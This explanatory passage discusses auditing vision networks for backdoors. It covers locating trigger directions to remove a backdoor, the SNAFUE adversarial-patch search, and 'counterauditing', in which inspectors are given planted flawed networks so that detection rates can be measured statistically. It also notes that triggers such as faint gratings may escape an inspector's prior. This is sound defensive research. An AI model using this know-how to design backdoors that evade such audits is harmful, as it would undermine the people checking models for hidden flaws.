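An inspector can check a description of a feature by changing the feature or the image and seeing whether the network's answer changes as expected. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes such a test. The researchers used their knowledge of a trigger to find a direction in the network's activations that represented it, then used that direction to remove the backdoor. That result is much better evidence than a picture that resembles the trigger. But the researchers had to know the trigger in advance, so the test can confirm a suspected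 problem but can't rule out others.

Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE for a similar test on images. They first made synthetic patches that caused a network to classify clothing as traffic-related objects, such as street signs. These patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs. They then searched about 265,000 real image patches for ones that the network represented similarly, and pasted the best candidates into the photographs instead. Only one of the 1,000 real patches they selected worked on at least half.

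The researchers suggest that the search, or this kind of attack, may not work well between very different categories. The synthetic patches may also have worked partly through patterns that people wouldn't notice, a danger the researchers mention for synthetic images in general. Either way, someone who named the object in a synthetic patch and expected a real version of it to have the same effect would usually have been wrong.

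### Planting features as a routine check

Denain and Steinhardt propose "counterauditing", deliberately giving inspectors flawed networks to see whether they notice. This measures the detection rate of the whole inspection, including the prior, the settings and the people. The inspectors shouldn't know which networks are flawed, and they should follow the same procedure they use in real inspections.

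A convincing result requires many planted flaws. An inspection with a true detection rate of only 78% would still find all 12 planted triggers about 5% of the time, because $0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$. To support a claim of a 99% detection rate with the same confidence, inspectors would have to find about 300 planted triggers without missing one.

The measured detection rate also applies only to the kinds of flaw that the researchers planted. Inspectors who use a natural-image prior need to include triggers that the prior is likely to hide, such as a faint, fine grating or a slight change in scanner grain. They should report the rate for these separately, because the overall rate could be high even if they found only forks and smiley faces and none of the gratings.
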